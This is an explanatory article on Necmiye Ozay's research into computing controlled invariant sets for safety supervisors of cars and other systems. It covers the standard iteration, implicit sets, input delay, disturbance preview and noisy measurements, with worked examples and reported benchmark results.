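# Necmiye Ozay's research on computing controlled invariant sets for safety

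## What is a controlled invariant set, and why is it hard to compute?

A controlled invariant set is a set of states from which a controller can keep a system within its safety limits forever. The idea belongs to control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and engineers use it to obtain safety guarantees for cars, robots and aircraft. Necmiye Ozay of the University of Michigan has worked on computing such sets since the 2010s, with her students and a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

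A car can be inside its lane and still be unable to avoid leaving it. If steering can reduce sideways speed by at most 0.8 metres per second every second, a car drifting towards the edge at one metre per second needs 1²/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 metres to stop drifting. If the edge is only half a metre away, the car will leave the lane whatever the controller does. At the same distance but with a drift of 0.6 metres per second, it would need 0.225 metres and could stay in the lane, so a safety check has to consider speed as well as position.

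### The model and the sets

The models in this work are mostly linear and advance in discrete steps of time:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ed

The state x is the list of numbers describing the system now. For a car in its lane, these might be sideways position, sideways speed, heading and turning rate. The input u is the action the controller chooses, such as a steering angle. The disturbance d is an outside influence, such as the curvature of the road. The state one step later is x⁺, and the matrices A, B and E determine how strongly x, u and d, respectively, affect it. The designer knows a bound on the disturbance but not its value in advance.

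The safe set contains the states, or the state and input pairs, that satisfy the safety limits at one moment. A robust controlled invariant set is a subset C of the safe set such that, at every state x in C, some allowed input u keeps the next state, Ax + Bu + Ed, inside C for every disturbance d within the bound. If there are no disturbances, it is simply called a controlled invariant set. Because the next state is also in C, a suitable input exists there too, so the system can be kept within the safety limits at every future step.

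The controller must choose its input before it knows the disturbance. Liu (2024) illustrates the effect of this in *Exploiting Structure in Safety Control* with a toy system that has two safe states. At one of them, the controller can always keep the system safe. At the other, each of the two possible disturbances can be countered by a different input, but no single input counters both. The second state is therefore not in the controlled invariant set, although it would be if the controller knew the next disturbance in advance.

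The union of two robust controlled invariant sets is also a robust controlled invariant set, because the input that keeps a state inside its original set also keeps it inside the union. The union of all such sets within the safe set is therefore the largest one, called the maximal set. Outside it, staying safe depends on which disturbances occur. Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020) prove in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* that, under a mild convergence assumption, disturbances can force the system to break a limit within finitely many steps from any state outside the maximal set. A designer can also use a smaller robust controlled invariant set, which gives the same safety guarantee for fewer states.

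The admissible inputs at a state are those that satisfy the limits and keep the next state in the invariant set. A safety supervisor, also called a safety filter, sits between another controller and the system. It passes on the other controller's input if that input is admissible and otherwise replaces it with an admissible one.

### The standard iteration

The usual way to compute the maximal set goes back to Dimitri Bertsekas. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, asked under what conditions feedback can hold an uncertain system in a given region for all time. The iteration starts from V₀, the safe set. Each later set V_{k+1} is the part of the safe set from which some input leads into V_k under every disturbance:

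V_{k+1} = { x in V₀ : for some allowed u, Ax + Bu + Ed is in V_k for every d }

V₁ leaves out the states from which a disturbance can force the system past a limit at the next step, and V₂ also leaves out the states from which this can happen within two steps. In general, V_k contains the states from which a controller can keep the system safe for at least k steps. Each set is either smaller than the previous one or equal to it, and if two successive sets are equal, the iteration has found the maximal set.

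Bertsekas also found that in some systems a state can belong to every V_k, so that a controller can keep the system safe for any number of steps fixed in advance, yet no controller can keep it safe forever. A compactness condition rules this out. The condition holds for linear models whose limits and disturbance bounds are polytopes, which are bounded regions described by finitely many linear inequalities.

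A system with a single state shows the iteration at work. Let x⁺ = 1.5x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 10, |d| ≤ 2 and |x| ≤ 32. Left alone, the state grows by half at every step. Suppose V_k is the interval from −v_k to v_k. To land in it under every disturbance, the controller must bring 1.5x + u to within v_k − 2 of zero. The input can contribute up to 10 towards that, so the controller succeeds exactly when 1.5|x| ≤ v_k − 2 + 10. Hence

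v_{k+1} = (v_k + 8)/1.5

Starting from 32, the half-widths are 26.67, 23.11, 20.74, 19.16 and so on. Their distance from 16 shrinks by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so the half-width is 16.28 after ten steps and never reaches 16. The maximal set is the interval from −16 to 16. Liu's general formula for one-dimensional systems gives the same half-width, (10 − 2)/(1.5 − 1) = 16.

At x = 16 the only admissible input is −10. It brings the state to 14, and the worst disturbance returns it to 16. At x = 10 every input from −10 to −1 is admissible, and at x = 0 every input is. From x = 17, even with full opposing input, the worst disturbance drives the state to 17.5, then 18.25, and past 32 at the seventh step. The maximal set therefore covers only half of the safe set. It would still end at 16 if the safety limit were 100 instead of 32, because its size depends on the strength of the input relative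 to the disturbance. A disturbance bound of 3 would cut the half-width to 14, and any bound above 6.67 would leave no invariant set.

Suppose an engineer stops the iteration early at V₃, which has half-width 20.74. At x = 20, the strongest input and the worst disturbance give 30 − 10 + 2 = 22, which lies outside V₃. A supervisor built on V₃ would therefore have no admissible input to substitute at that state. V₃ guarantees only three safe steps. Every iterate larger than the maximal set has the same flaw. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, point out that in general no safe feedback law follows from such a set, however closely it approximates the maximal one. They note that failure to terminate also occurs in one of the most popular settings, a controllable system without disturbances whose constraints are polytopes around the origin.

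They also offer a remedy for this difficulty. The engineer adds a small fictitious disturbance of size ρ to every step and stops once two successive sets differ by no more than ρ. The last set is then invariant for the real system. With ρ = 0.5, the recursion in the example becomes v_{k+1} = (v_k + 7.5)/1.5. At the seventh step, v falls from 16.49 to 15.995, a change of less than ρ, so the iteration can stop. The resulting interval lies inside the maximal set and is almost as large. The remedy still requires the iteration, however, and with more than a handful of states, the individual steps become hard to compute.

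### Growth with the number of states

In one dimension, each step takes one line of arithmetic. With several states, a computer stores V_k as a list of linear inequalities. It tightens each inequality to allow for the worst-case disturbance and substitutes Ax + Bu for the next state, which quickly yields a polytope of pairs (x, u). But V_{k+1} contains only states, so the computer must project that polytope onto the state coordinates, keeping each x that is paired with at least one u.

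The classical method is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which Joseph Fourier proposed in 1827 and Theodore Motzkin again in 1936. To remove an input u, it sorts the inequalities into lower and upper bounds on u. A suitable u exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so each pair of a lower and an upper bound becomes a new inequality. In the example above, two of each give four inequalities, of which two are trivially true and two are the new limits on x. Fifty of each give 2,500. If those split evenly into lower and upper bounds on a second input, removing it gives more than 1.5 million. Most of the new inequalities are redundant, but finding out which takes further computation. According to *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* (2018), the original version of the algorithm has double exponential complexity. Every step of the iteration needs a projection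 that starts from the previous step's output, and Rungger and Tabuada put the worst-case complexity as exponential in the number of steps.

In practice, computation is limited to systems with few states. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, put the limit at about four states for the exact polytope computation. Three years later, Liu estimated that the best discrete-time methods barely handle more than five states and that continuous-time methods reach about ten.

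The computation is also difficult with a grid of points instead of polytopes. In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016) tried both approaches on a car-following model with three states, using computers with the same processor speed. The polytope computation took 1 minute and 50 seconds. Building the grid model took 70 hours, and computing a controller from it took another 18. The grid had a spacing of 0.5 over speeds up to 35 metres per second, gaps up to 200 metres and lead-car speeds up to 20 metres per second, or roughly 1.2 million points. Adding a fourth state with a hundred grid values would multiply the number of points by a hundred.

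Grid computations are now much faster for monotone systems, in which a larger state leads to a larger next state. In *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) process three-dimensional grids of a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds. Their method also requires that if a state is in the safe set, all smaller states are too. For general systems, they too describe the standard algorithms as scaling poorly with the number of states.

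Another option is to describe the sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments. Accounting for the input then takes almost no computation, because the computer only appends more segments. The disturbance is harder to handle, because each step has to subtract its effect from the target set, and the difference of two zonotopes is in general not a zonotope. Constrained zonotopes, a richer family, do not remove the difficulty. In *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact description of polynomial size for the result. They instead compute a somewhat smaller set that an algorithm can find quickly.

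### The research programme

The work grew out of vehicle safety. Nilsson and colleagues, including Ozay and Paulo Tabuada of UCLA, started with the published standards for adaptive cruise control, a driver aid that keeps a set speed or a set distance to the car ahead. They rewrote the requirements as logical formulas and computed a controller from them. The controller is called "correct by construction" because the proof of correctness comes with it. One requirement was to stay at least one second behind the car ahead at all times, braking no harder than 0.3 times gravity.

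No controller can meet that requirement if a slow car cuts in directly ahead of a fast one. The researchers therefore computed the set of combinations of speed, gap and lead-car speed from which a controller can meet the requirement, and their guarantee covers only cut-ins that result in one of these combinations. The set shrank when they allowed the lead car to brake at 3 metres per second squared instead of 0.97, and to drive and accelerate faster, much as the interval in the one-dimensional example does under a larger disturbance.

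Three states were enough for that problem, but steering needs more. Liu and colleagues also report a non-negligible delay between command and effect when they deployed such controllers on real cars. The standard way to model such a delay adds still more states.

Ozay received her doctorate from Northeastern University in 2010 and joined the University of Michigan in 2013 after three years at the California Institute of Technology, according to *Necmiye Ozay*, a profile from the Swedish research network ELLIIT. Michigan's *Necmiye Ozay* page lists her as Professor of Robotics and Electrical and Computer Engineering, and she became a Fellow of the engineering society IEEE in 2025. Liren Yang worked with her at Michigan on zonotope methods and delayed inputs. Zexiang Liu's 2024 dissertation, which she supervised, gives the best overview of the programme.

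At UCLA, Tzanis Anevlavis and Tabuada had been working on the same computation. They published papers on it in 2019 and 2020, and joint papers with Liu and Ozay from 2021, according to the references in *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021). *Controlled invariant sets* (Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents the collaboration's main result, a method that avoids both the iteration and the projection by working with implicit sets, which consist of pairs of a state and a finite input sequence.

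Liu writes that these methods are hard to use on real systems because they require a lot of computation and because guaranteeing safety against every disturbance makes them conservative. Most research tries to approximate the maximal set of a given system more closely or with less computation, and Liu does the same in the first half of the dissertation. In the second half, Liu studies how to enlarge the maximal set itself, for instance by giving the controller advance knowledge of the disturbance, and what a controller should do when the system is already outside the set.

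## How can the sets be computed for systems with many states?

Anevlavis and colleagues replace the standard iteration with a single calculation that finds the combinations of a starting state and a planned sequence of inputs that are safe forever. The result is a list of linear inequalities, which a computer can produce even for a system with 200 states.

### From boxes to input sequences

The method grew out of a 2019 algorithm by Anevlavis and Tabuada that works "in two moves", which they review and extend in *A simple hierarchy for computing controlled invariant sets* (2020). The first move adds variables so that the safe set becomes a union of boxes in a larger space, where a formula gives the maximal invariant set. The second move projects that set back onto the original states, so the algorithm needs only one projection instead of a series. The 2020 version also lets the state travel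 around a loop of several boxes, which can enlarge the computed set.

Boxes often fit the maximal set badly, so in *An enhanced hierarchy for (robust) controlled invariance*, Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues also tried a version without them, looking for states that a repeating sequence of inputs keeps safe. They tested both versions on a five-state model of a truck with two trailers. With loops of up to five steps, the boxes never covered more than 5.78% of the maximal set's volume. The version with repeating inputs covered 82% with a constant input and 97% with a cycle of five inputs. Almost all the computing time still went into the projection, which the later method makes optional.

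### The implicit method

The method first changes what the controller chooses. Instead of choosing u directly, the controller adds a correction u′ to a fixed feedback rule, so that u = Kx + u′. The model becomes

x⁺ = (A + BK)x + Bu′ + Ed

A system is controllable if its inputs can steer it from any state to any other. For such a system, some matrix K makes A + BK nilpotent, which means that (A + BK)^ν is zero for some ν no larger than the number of states. After ν steps, the starting state no longer influences the current one.

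After this change, the controller can still produce any input u by choosing u′ = u − Kx, and the limits on u become limits on Kx + u′. The invariant sets therefore stay the same. From here on, A and u stand for A + BK and u′.

The second step restricts the planned inputs to sequences with r free steps followed by a cycle of λ steps that repeats forever. A list of r + λ inputs then describes an infinite plan. Without disturbances, the state after t steps is

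x_t = Aᵗx₀ + Bu_{t−1} + ABu_{t−2} + … + A^{t−1}Bu₀

From t = ν onwards, the first term is zero and the state depends only on the last ν inputs. From t = ν + r onwards, all of those inputs belong to the cycle, so the states repeat every λ steps. A plan that respects the limits at the first ν + r + λ time steps, from t = 0 to t = ν + r + λ − 1, therefore respects them forever.

Disturbances add a similar sum to the state, and only the last ν of them matter. The method tightens each limit by the largest amount this sum could contribute. Every condition is then a set of linear inequalities in the starting state and the planned inputs. With 200 states, 400 inequalities for the safe set and a cycle of two steps, there are about 80,000 inequalities in total.

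The pairs of states and plans that satisfy the list form the implicit set. Its projection onto the states is a robust controlled invariant set. If a state has a safe plan and the controller applies the first input, the rest of the plan is safe from the next state whatever the disturbance, and it again consists of free steps and a cycle. The next state is therefore in the projection too. A computer can test whether a given state is in the projection, without computing the projection itself, by searching for one safe plan. This search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly.

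The repeating inputs are needed only to compute the set. After that, a controller can choose any admissible input at each step.

### Two worked examples

In the one-state example of the previous section, x⁺ = 1.5x + u + d, the iteration approached a half-width of 16 without reaching it. The implicit method gives this half-width directly. The feedback u = −1.5x + u′ turns the model into x⁺ = u′ + d, so ν = 1. With a constant u′ (r = 0, λ = 1), only times 0 and 1 need checking.

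At time 1 the state is u′ + d, so the actual input is −1.5(u′ + d) + u′ = −0.5u′ − 1.5d. This input must stay between −10 and 10 for every disturbance d between −2 and 2, which requires |u′| ≤ 14. At time 0 the actual input is −1.5x + u′, which must also stay between −10 and 10. A suitable u′ exists exactly when 1.5|x| ≤ 24, or |x| ≤ 16.

The next example has two states and no disturbance:

x₁⁺ = x₂, x₂⁺ = u, with |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.5 and |u| ≤ 0.25

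Here A is already nilpotent, with ν = 2. Under a constant input u, the system passes through (x₁, x₂), then (x₂, u), and then stays at (u, u). The third state is always safe. The second is safe if |x₂ − u| ≤ 0.5, and since |u| ≤ 0.25, a suitable u exists exactly when |x₂| ≤ 0.75. The computed set is therefore the set of safe states with |x₂| ≤ 0.75.

No invariant set can be larger. Whatever input u the controller chooses, the next state is (x₂, u). If |x₂| exceeds 0.75, no allowed u lies within 0.5 of x₂, so the system breaks a limit at the next step.

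The example also shows that the controller doesn't have to follow the plan. From (1, 0.75), the only safe constant input is 0.25, which leads to (0.75, 0.25). Under the plan, the controller would then apply 0.25 again, but every input from −0.25 to 0.25 keeps the next state in the set.

### How close the sets come to the maximal set

A designer can enlarge the set by allowing longer plans. Adding a free step never shrinks it, because a plan with r free steps is also a plan with r + 1. Lengthening the cycle is guaranteed not to shrink the set if the new length is a multiple of the old length.

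For systems without disturbances, Anevlavis and colleagues prove that the method finds a non-empty set whenever one exists. They also prove convergence to the maximal set if a fixed point, meaning a state and an input at which the system stays where it is (x = Ax + Bu), lies in the interior of the safe set. The distance to the maximal set is then eventually at most c·aʳ, for some constant c and some a below 1. The theorem gives no values for c and a, so a designer cannot use it to work out in advance how many free steps are enough.

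Their counterexample shows why the condition is needed. It has the same dynamics as the two-state example, but the safe set is 1.5x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 2x₂ with x₁ ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1. (The published version has −1 ≤ x₁ instead of x₁ ≤ 1, which would leave the set unbounded.) The safe set is a thin triangle with one corner at the origin, the only fixed point. Every state in it belongs to the maximal set, because the controller can always pick an input between x₂/2 and x₂/1.5. But from any state except the origin, the inputs must keep shrinking by at least a third per step without reaching zero. A repeating cycle of inputs can't do this, so the method finds only the origin, no matter how long the plan is.

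This is a borderline case. If the safe set is slightly wider, so that the origin lies inside it, the sets converge again. If it is slightly smaller and excludes the origin, no invariant set exists.

With disturbances, the sets may converge to a set smaller than the maximal one. Apart from the fixed feedback Kx, the inputs are planned in advance and cannot react to disturbances, so one plan has to work for every possible sequence of them. The limit consists of the states from which a ν-step plan leads safely into a target set. This target is the maximal set for the system without disturbances, computed under tightened constraints and then widened by the accumulated disturbances. When the paper appeared, it was not known how much smaller the limit is than the maximal set. If a constant input yields an empty set, so will every longer plan, which gives a quick test of whether the method can work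 at all.

In *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, Liu and Ozay (2022) study a procedure that converges to the maximal set despite disturbances. It starts from a small invariant set and repeatedly adds the states from which the controller can enter the current set in one step. In the one-state example, the interval from −2 to 2 is invariant. The half-width then grows from 2 to 6.67, 9.78 and 11.85, approaching 16. The standard iteration uses the same formula, but here every interval is invariant, so an engineer can stop at any time.

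They prove that these sets converge exponentially fast to the maximal set if the starting set lies in the interior of a later set. A linear program can check this condition when the sets are polytopes. Earlier convergence results covered only systems without disturbances. The controller may respond to each disturbance as it occurs, which is why the sets converge to the maximal set rather than a smaller one. However, computing the sets explicitly again requires a projection at every step.

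### Speed and size in tests

Anevlavis and colleagues measured run times on randomly generated safe sets, for systems already in nilpotent form. Without disturbances, computing the implicit set took less than 0.5 seconds for 200 states and a safe set with 400 inequalities, and about 5 seconds for 100 states and 10,000 inequalities. With disturbances, they tested systems with up to 20 states, because tightening the limits takes most of the run time. These times include writing down the inequalities but not projecting them.

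They compared the volumes of their sets with those of the maximal set and of sets from two other methods, one that computes polytopes with few faces and one that computes ellipsoids. The table gives the volumes as percentages of the maximal set's volume, for the case without disturbances.

| States | Implicit, r = 0, λ = 2 | Implicit, r = 4, λ = 2 | Simple polytopes | Ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
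| 2 | 100 | 100 | 42.43 | 45.69 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 16.31 | 24.66 |
| 4 | 99.92 | 100 | 3.69 | 14.41 |
| 5 | 99.75 | 100 | 0.47 | 10.50 |
| 6 | 97.81 | 100 | 0 | 3.89 |

Ellipsoids were bound to score badly on volume in many dimensions, since even the largest ball inside a six-dimensional cube fills only 8% of it. They were slightly faster to compute than the implicit sets. Still, the gap in volume is large, and the implicit sets did almost as well with disturbances, covering between 97.91% and 100% with r = 4 and λ = 2.

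The comparison stops at six states because the standard software had not finished computing the maximal set for seven states after several hours. The tests with 200 states therefore show that the method is fast, but not that the sets it computes are large. The only assurance that the sets become large is the convergence theorem, which applies only as r grows.

Strong disturbances are the method's main weakness. In a test with four states and inputs of at most 0.5, the researchers raised the disturbance bound in steps of 0.05. With r = 2 and λ = 2, the method covered 98.1% of the maximal set at a bound of 0.20, 91.8% at 0.25 and only 10.5% at 0.30. At 0.35 it found no set, although a maximal set still existed. Coverage fell sharply because the tightened limits left only 0.1% of the safe set's original volume at 0.30 and none at 0.35.

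### Plans that react to disturbances

In *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, the same four researchers let the plan depend on the disturbances. For example, a car can measure the curvature of the road ahead before it steers. The planner becomes a finite automaton, a device with limited memory that reads each disturbance and selects an input. In its main form, it stores the last few disturbances and has a separate planned input for each possible history. Only the corners of the disturbance bound need to be considered, so the number of histories is finite. Because A is nilpotent, there are also finitely many states to check, and the conditions are again a list of linear inequalities.

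If the controller cannot measure a disturbance before acting, it can still react one step later. Treating the input as an additional state extends the same method to this case.

The researchers tried this on a lane-keeping model with four states and a speed of 30 metres per second. When they bounded the curvature term by 0.03, repeating inputs with a cycle of 14 steps gave an empty set. Reactive plans gave sets that covered more than 99.8% of the maximal set, whether or not the car could measure the curvature in advance. With a bound of 0.07, only reactive plans with advance measurement gave a nonempty set, which had 74.75% of the maximal set's volume. Computations with reactive plans took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 13 to 22 seconds for the maximal set.

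The number of histories also limits the method. With two extreme disturbance values, the number of histories doubles at each step, and the number of inequalities grows accordingly. For a chain of ten integrators, in which each state accumulates the next, the method found a non-empty set, whereas repeating inputs had already failed at four states. But it took 339 seconds and produced about 360,000 inequalities. For a truck with four trailers, which has nine states, it returned an empty set after 163 seconds. It is unknown whether a non-empty set exists, because the computation of the maximal set did not finish within an hour.

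### Other approaches in 2026

Other groups have recently studied nonlinear systems, which the implicit method does not cover directly. Sonmez and colleagues use a grid to compute the maximal set for monotone systems. In these systems, the safe cells in each column of the grid form an unbroken stack, so the computer stores only the height of each stack and updates all the heights in parallel. A three-dimensional grid with a billion cells needs only about a million stored numbers. For a cruise-control model with five states and 10¹¹ cells, the computation took 4.94 seconds on one graphics card.

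That is extremely fast, but as with any grid, the table grows exponentially with the number of states. This method therefore can't handle twenty states, while the implicit method can if the model is linear. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) also divides the states into grid boxes. For each box, it splits the possible inputs into finitely many regions, with boundaries where the bounds on the next state cross a grid line.

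Language models offer a way to avoid grids. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) have a model propose a formula for a set, along with a feedback rule if the system has inputs. Automatic solvers and the proof checker Lean then check every condition, and failed attempts go back to the model as hints. In one two-state example, the model proposed the unit disc. Solvers confirmed three of the four conditions, and Lean verified a proof of the last one on the third attempt. The method produced verified results for 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one try. Twenty-five of the problems had five or more states.

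Those 105 problems include proofs of stability as well as invariant sets, so the success rate is not directly comparable with the volume figures above. Cao and colleagues also verify each set for one feedback rule and do not try to make it as large as possible. A small set may force a safety supervisor to override inputs that a larger one would allow.

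## What if inputs are delayed, or the state and model are uncertain?

The methods described so far assume that inputs take effect immediately, that the controller knows the exact state, and that the model is correct. In real cars, inputs take effect after a delay, and Liu, Yang and Ozay showed how to handle a fixed delay exactly with little extra computation. Noisy measurements and unknown models are harder to handle, and the methods for them give smaller sets or weaker guarantees.

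### Delayed inputs

If an input takes τ steps to act, the model becomes

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t−τ) + Ed(t)

When inputs are delayed by τ steps, the last τ inputs sent have not yet taken effect. Whether the system can stay safe depends on these inputs as well as on the current state, so the obvious approach is to store them as extra states. With n states and m inputs, this gives n + mτ dimensions. A car with four states, one steering input and a delay of ten steps needs 14 dimensions, far more than the standard iteration can handle.

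Liu and colleagues instead predict the state at the time when the next input will act. Apart from disturbances, the current state and the stored inputs already determine it:

x̂(t) = A^τ x(t) + A^{τ−1}Bu(t−τ) + … + Bu(t−1)

One step later, the prediction is

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + A^τ Ed(t)

This is a system with n states and no delay, so the usual methods apply to it. But a disturbance now enters with the factor A^τ, because it has τ steps to grow before the next input can counter it. The safe set also shrinks, because the true state can differ from the prediction by the accumulated effect of τ disturbances, and the prediction has to stay at least that far inside the limits.

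Let Ĉ be the maximal set for the prediction within this tightened safe set. A state and its stored inputs belong to the delayed system's invariant set if the prediction lies in Ĉ and the stored inputs keep the system safe until the next input acts, whatever the disturbances. Both conditions are lists of linear inequalities, so the computer only has to combine them. All the projections take place in n dimensions.

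The result is the maximal set, because no combination that fails either condition is safe. If the stored inputs do not keep the system safe, disturbances can push the state past a limit before any new input acts. If the prediction lies outside Ĉ, disturbances can force it out of the tightened safe set within finitely many steps. Another τ disturbances can then push the true state past a limit before a new input can prevent it.

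A smaller invariant set for the prediction also works, though the resulting invariant set for the delayed system may not be maximal. If n itself is large, an engineer could therefore compute Ĉ with the implicit method.

### Preview against delay

Long delays are dangerous because unknown disturbances accumulate. If the controller knows the next p disturbances, with p no larger than τ, it can include them in the prediction, so only k = τ − p remain unknown. The factor A^τ becomes A^k, and the safe set shrinks by the effect of k disturbances instead of τ. If p equals τ, the prediction problem is the same as for a system with no delay and no preview.

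The paper's example is the one-state system of the earlier sections with a stronger input and a delay:

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t−τ) + d(t), with |u| ≤ 20, |d| ≤ 2 and |x| ≤ 32

The unknown disturbances can total as much as 2(1 + 1.5 + … + 1.5^{k−1}) = 4(1.5^k − 1), so the prediction has to stay within 32 − 4(1.5^k − 1) of zero. The disturbance acting on the prediction can be as large as 2·1.5^k.

| Unknown disturbances k | Half-width of tightened safe set | Largest disturbance on the prediction | Does an invariant set exist? |
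|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | yes |
| 2 | 27 | 4.5 | yes |
| 3 | 22.5 | 6.75 | yes |
| 4 | 15.75 | 10.125 | yes |
| 5 | 5.625 | 15.19 | no |

At k = 4, the strongest input and the worst disturbance take the prediction from 15.75 to 1.5 × 15.75 − 20 + 10.125 = 13.75, so the whole tightened interval is invariant. At k = 5, the disturbance alone is larger than the interval's half-width, so no input can keep the prediction inside. Without preview, the system therefore tolerates a delay of at most four steps. A delay of 20 steps requires 16 steps of preview.

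With a delay of one step and no preview, the conditions are |x| ≤ 32 and |1.5x + u₁| ≤ 30, where u₁ is the stored input. At x = 32, the system can stay safe only if the controller has already sent an input of −18 or lower.

For τ = 1, the direct method of storing past inputs as states was slightly faster than the prediction method, taking 0.60 seconds instead of 0.77. For τ = 20 and p = 16, the direct method had to work in 37 dimensions and took 1,622 seconds, while the prediction method took 3.0 seconds.

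Liu and colleagues also simulated lane keeping at 30 metres per second with a steering delay of ten steps, or one second. The car had to stay within 0.9 metres of the lane centre and within limits on sideways speed, heading and turning rate. The disturbance was road curvature, with a range based on Michigan's road design manual. The researchers assumed that a camera or map shows the curvature eight steps ahead, which is 24 metres at that speed. Counting the stored inputs and previewed values, the system has 22 dimensions, and computing its maximal invariant set took 249 seconds. With fewer than eight steps of preview, no invariant set exists.

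They then had a supervisor correct a standard steering controller on a winding road. When the supervisor used a set computed without delay or preview, the car left the safe region after 4.9 seconds. When it used a set that accounted for both, the car stayed within all the limits. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the delay from that of the preview. The method also requires a known, constant delay. The researchers were still working on uncertain delays and left varying delays for later.

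### How much preview is worth having

Preview can help even without a delay, but each additional step adds dimensions to the computation. In *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control* (2023), Liu and Ozay therefore studied how quickly the value of additional steps declines.

For each number p of preview steps, they consider the states from which a controller can stay safe forever for at least one sequence of previewed disturbances. This set grows with p, but never beyond the maximal set of an imaginary system in which the controller chooses the disturbances as well as the inputs. The sets approach a limit as p grows, and the "safety regret" of p steps of preview is the greatest distance from any point of that limit to the nearest point of the set for p.

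In the original one-state example, with |u| ≤ 10 and no delay, their formula gives a half-width of 24 − 8/1.5^p for p steps of preview. Without preview this is 16, as before. One step of preview raises it to 18.67, two steps to 20.44 and five to 22.95. The regret is 8/1.5^p, so it falls by a third with each additional step of preview but never reaches zero.

For linear systems, Liu and Ozay prove that the regret decays exponentially under fairly mild conditions. The imaginary system must be stabilisable and have an equilibrium strictly inside the limits, and some length of preview must give a non-empty set. The last condition matters because preview cannot make up for a weak input. If x⁺ = u + d, with |x| and |u| at most 1 and |d| at most 5, a disturbance of 5 pushes x past its limit however early the controller knows about it.

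Safety regret is a generous measure because it counts a state if at least one sequence of disturbances makes it safe. In the one-state example, the states that are safe for every possible preview still end at 16, however large p is. From x = 20, the controller can stay safe only if the coming disturbances push the state back towards zero. The benefit of preview in this example is that a supervisor can recognise such cases.

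In several applications, the set stops growing after a few steps of preview. It reaches its limit at seven steps for lane keeping and at ten for a two-legged robot that follows a planned pattern of foot pressure. For a wind turbine that measures the approaching wind with lasers, the set of states from which a standard predictive controller can meet its constraints stops growing after four steps.

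Liu and Ozay's *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) also describes a class of systems in which preview beyond n steps never enlarges the set. The n states form a chain. At each step, every state takes the value of the next one plus a disturbance, and the last state takes the value of the input plus a disturbance. Each state has its own upper and lower limit, while the input is unlimited. An input moves along the chain and leaves it after n steps, so later disturbances cannot affect it. One more step of preview can still give the controller more admissible inputs, but preview beyond n + 1 steps has no benefit.

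They worked out an example with a chain of ten states, each limited to ±1. Without preview, an input may pick up ten disturbances as it moves along the chain, so each disturbance can be at most 0.1. With preview, the controller can shift the input to compensate for predictable drift. Then only the difference between the first and last positions matters. That difference involves nine disturbances and may be as large as 2, so the bound rises to 2/9, about 0.22. Six steps of preview are enough to reach it.

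Limits on the input can destroy this property. The one-state example becomes a chain after a change of input, but it still gains from every additional step. Engineers can convert any controllable system into a chain, but doing so usually makes simple limits on its states and inputs more complicated. When Liu and Ozay used the chain formula for lane keeping, the resulting set was even smaller than the one without preview.

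### Noisy measurements

Both preview papers assume the controller sees the coming disturbances exactly. A noisy preview amounts to a noisy measurement of part of the state, which is difficult to handle in general. An input that is admissible at the measured state may be unsafe at the true one.

An exact solution must track all the states compatible with the measurements so far. A system with N discrete states can have 2^N such sets. In *Efficient Safety Control Synthesis with Imperfect State Information* (2020), Yang and Ozay propose two methods that need less computation because, after the start, they use only the latest measurement. Both treat the measurement as the state. The next measurement depends on the current one, the input, the disturbance and the noise in both measurements, so a standard algorithm can search for an invariant set of measurements. The methods differ in how they convert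 between measurements and true states.

One method starts with every measurement that a safe state could produce, finds an invariant set of measurements, and keeps only the states whose measurements are certain to fall in that set. The controller then needs only the measurements. The method guarantees safety only if the noise never makes an unsafe state completely indistinguishable from safe ones. This condition holds, for example, if the safe set and the noise bound are convex and bounded.

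The other method starts with the measurements that only safe states could produce and finds an invariant set among them. It then keeps every state that could produce a measurement in that set. The controller must know the initial state exactly, because the first real measurement may fall outside the set. The controller replaces that measurement with one in the set that the initial state could have produced. From the next step on, the real measurements always fall in the set.

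Knowing the initial state doesn't always give a larger set. In one example, the safe set is a square and the noise bound is a small diamond. The method that doesn't assume a known initial state recovers the whole square. The method that does assume one shrinks the square by the diamond and then expands it again, which cuts off the corners. In a second example, knowing the initial state does give the larger set.

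Both methods may find no safe set unless the controller can move the state inwards by more than the uncertainty caused by noise. In an example with six discrete states, exact tracking finds three from which the system can stay safe, while the method that doesn't assume a known starting state returns the empty set.

Yang and Ozay tested that method on a simulated Baron 58, a small twin-engined aircraft, taxiing at 5 metres per second. A camera under the aircraft estimated its distance from the centreline and its heading. They assumed that these estimates were wrong by at most 0.02 metres and 0.4 degrees, and that the other two states were known exactly. The aircraft stayed within its limits, although the errors sometimes exceeded the assumed bounds near the centreline, where the landing gear hid part of the painted line. The guarantee does not cover such errors. They probably did no harm because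 the aircraft was in the middle of the invariant set, but near the edge they could have been dangerous.

### Learning the model from data

Engineers often estimate a model from measurements and then compute an invariant set for it. *Data-driven computation of minimal robust control invariant set* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, including Ozay, 2018) combines the two steps. The researchers wanted a small set rather than a large one, to show that a car stays close to the lane centre.

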